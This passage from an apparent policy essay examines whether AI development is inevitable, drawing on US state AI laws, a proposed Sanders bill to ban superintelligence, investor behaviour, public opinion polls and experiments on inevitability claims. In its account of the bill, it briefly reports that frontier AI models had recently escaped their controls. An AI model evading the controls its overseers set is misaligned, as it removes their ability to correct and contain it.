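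In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against stopping states from enforcing their AI laws. Senators would have had little reason to protect that power if most of them had believed that restraining AI was hopeless. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 that September, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed a similar New York law, the RAISE Act, in December. Both laws passed despite the industry's spending on lobbying.

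These two laws are evidence that regulation isn't futile, but they aren't evidence that AI can be stopped. Neither law slows development, and a legislator could vote for both while still thinking superintelligence was certain to arrive.

The industry has also won fights without this argument. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stronger California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. In his veto message, he objected that the bill targeted models by their size and cost instead of how people used them. He also wrote that the state could not afford to wait for a catastrophe before acting, so he was not treating AI's course as beyond the state's control.

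A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026 contradicts the claim that nobody can stop AI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Most people in the field would call a system that only matches people AGI, so the ban would apply earlier than its title implies. A new cabinet-level agency would monitor frontier models and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Courts could dissolve companies that broke the law, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty similar to that for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The sponsors also want international agreements and export controls to stop other countries from building superintelligence.

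AI executives influenced Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligent AI, though not in the way most of them would have wanted. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that his office justified the bill partly by citing the companies' statements that they would pause if AI became hard to operate safely, and recent incidents in which their models had escaped controls. Sanders takes seriously the claim that superintelligence may be coming, and he wants to ban it. The bill's supporters include a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

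According to the same report, the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Common Dreams reported that after the November elections, Sanders urged "the new Democratic majority" to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development. Trump could still veto such a law. He has plainly heard the race argument, though he described trade with China as a contest long before anyone pitched AI to him.

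### Investors and competitors

The best-documented case of an inevitability claim followed by funding is Altman's 2015 email to Musk, who later funded OpenAI. But Musk already feared AI and distrusted Google, so he might have funded a rival lab without being told that AI was unstoppable.

The effect of these claims on share prices is hard to isolate because other news usually arrives at the same time. Meta's shares rose about 11% the day after Zuckerberg published his memo on superintelligence, but the company had also reported much better results than investors expected. In August 2025 Altman told reporters that investors were overexcited about AI, and within days Nvidia's shares fell 3.5% and the software company Palantir's fell more than 9% in a single day. Traders had also been reading a report from a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that said 95% of organisations were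 getting no return from generative AI.

It is also hard to assess how Amodei's September 2026 call to pace frontier AI development affected investors, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed its shares by then.

Bond yields are another way to test whether investors expect AI to transform the economy. People who expect AI to make them much richer, or to kill them, have less reason to save now. If either belief spread, borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates to attract savings. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined American bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 and found that long-term yields fell on average. This suggests that the releases did not make bond investors more confident of a radical transformation. They studied reactions to new models rather than to executives' claims, and their result predates the rapid progress of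 2026.

An AI lab can raise the money it needs without convincing most investors. Suppose 100 investment funds each have $1 billion to spend, and only five believe that superintelligence is near. A lab that wants $5 billion can raise all of it from those five.

Competitors in AI development may be the most important people for these claims to convince. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. They don't test this argument, but they trace one way the belief could have spread. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which Altman and Musk both endorsed, used surveys of experts to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. In the more recent survey that Fisher and Severini examine, only 31% of those invited replied, and about 68% of respondents came from conferences that the surveys' creators ran. People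 who attend these conferences and answer these surveys are more likely to think AGI is worth forecasting, and their views could then reach company founders as if they were the neutral judgement of the field.

Altman's email, in which he expressed hope of beating Google, fits this account well. But Sanders also thinks superintelligence may be close, and he wants to ban it. Believing that AGI is near pushes people to race mainly when they think that they could win and that nobody could stop their rivals.

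### What the public wants and what it expects

Most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly. In a February 2026 survey, 63% of adults said so and 2% said it was advancing too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In an October AP-NORC poll, the figures were 64% and 8%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The two surveys can't show whether the summer's incidents changed opinion, because 16% of Pew's respondents were unsure, while nearly everyone in the later poll gave an opinion.

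Support for an actual pause is lower. In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, taken just after Amodei's September essay, 48% wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% didn't know, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026).

The race argument seems to have persuaded the public less than it has persuaded Trump. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* describes a 2023 poll, commissioned by the AI Policy Institute think tank, in which a majority of voters rejected the "better us than China" argument in each of the five ways it was put to them.

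Similar attitudes exist outside the United States. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment run in December 2025 in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Participants judged hypothetical policies with varying features, which let researchers infer how much each feature mattered to them. People in all seven countries strongly supported regulation, and they generally put safety before innovation and preferred international rules to national ones. That is mildly encouraging for a joint agreement between the United States and China, although the Chinese government does not have to follow public opinion.

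No representative survey seems to have asked directly whether people think AI development can be slowed, so the best evidence is what they expect to happen. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey of American adults, 73% favoured slow, heavily regulated development and only 5% wanted advanced AI as quickly as possible. Yet around half expected companies to develop it quickly with minimal safeguards. If exactly half did, at least 23% of respondents wanted slow development but expected the opposite. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so its wording deserves some caution.

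In a March 2026 Ipsos poll, 66% of Americans agreed that AI development needs to slow down, and 76% felt that people need to keep up with it, according to the *AI Polling Memo* (2026) from Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. At least 42% must have agreed with both statements. These people may well take Huang's advice to use AI at work while wishing that companies would develop it more slowly, and sellers will count their subscriptions as demand.

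A person can expect Congress to do nothing and still believe that it could act, so expecting an outcome isn't the same as thinking it inevitable. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who worries about losing his job to self-driving trucks, told reporters for the AP-NORC poll, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." He is right that one truck driver can't control it, but Musk, who has far more power to do something about it, said much the same about himself in July.

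Some people think it is too late to stop AI. When Live Science asked its readers about superintelligence in September 2025, 46% of 1,787 respondents wanted to stop AI development immediately and 30% wanted to delay it until there were proper safeguards, according to its article *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'*. Most of those who left comments thought things had already gone too far. The respondents chose to take part, and the commenters may not be typical even of them. But the comments show how someone can oppose a technology without wanting to campaign against it.

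### Does calling AI inevitable change people's minds?

In a YouGov (2026) survey for *The Economist*, 54% of Americans agreed with Altman's statement that AI will change jobs as earlier technologies did. This doesn't show that he persuaded them, since many probably thought so before he said it. To measure influence, researchers have to show a message to some people, chosen at random, and not to others.

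Several experiments have come close to testing the effect of inevitability claims. In *Automation and the future of work*, Jeffrey (2021) tested 2,500 British residents and found that making people feel more vulnerable to automation did not increase their support for redistribution, and sometimes reduced it. Support rose only when they also read arguments that the resulting inequality was unfair. This suggests that forecasting mass job loss won't by itself build support for a basic income, but Jeffrey tested arguments about fairness, not inevitability.

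Researchers presented people in the United States, Germany and Italy with competing political narratives about AI's effect on the economy. The narratives shifted people's policy preferences in the expected directions but reduced their political engagement, which the researchers measured partly through online petitions. People may have disengaged because they felt resigned, or because they disliked the political messages.

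In another experiment, business decision-makers who read an article arguing that bias in algorithms is unavoidable became more likely to abandon AI and return to human review. Telling people that a harm is inevitable can therefore turn them against the technology, if they can still choose not to use it. Executives who say that both AI and its dangers are inevitable imply that people don't have that choice.

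None of these experiments compares people who hear that AI is unstoppable with people who hear that it isn't. Researchers could easily do this by showing one group Musk's remark that he couldn't stop AI if he wanted to, another Alexandr Wang's that "this path is not inevitable", and a third nothing. They could then ask everyone whether they want a pause and offer them a petition to sign. If the group that read Musk's remark wanted a pause as much as the others but signed less often, the claim would have discouraged people from acting without changing what they wanted.
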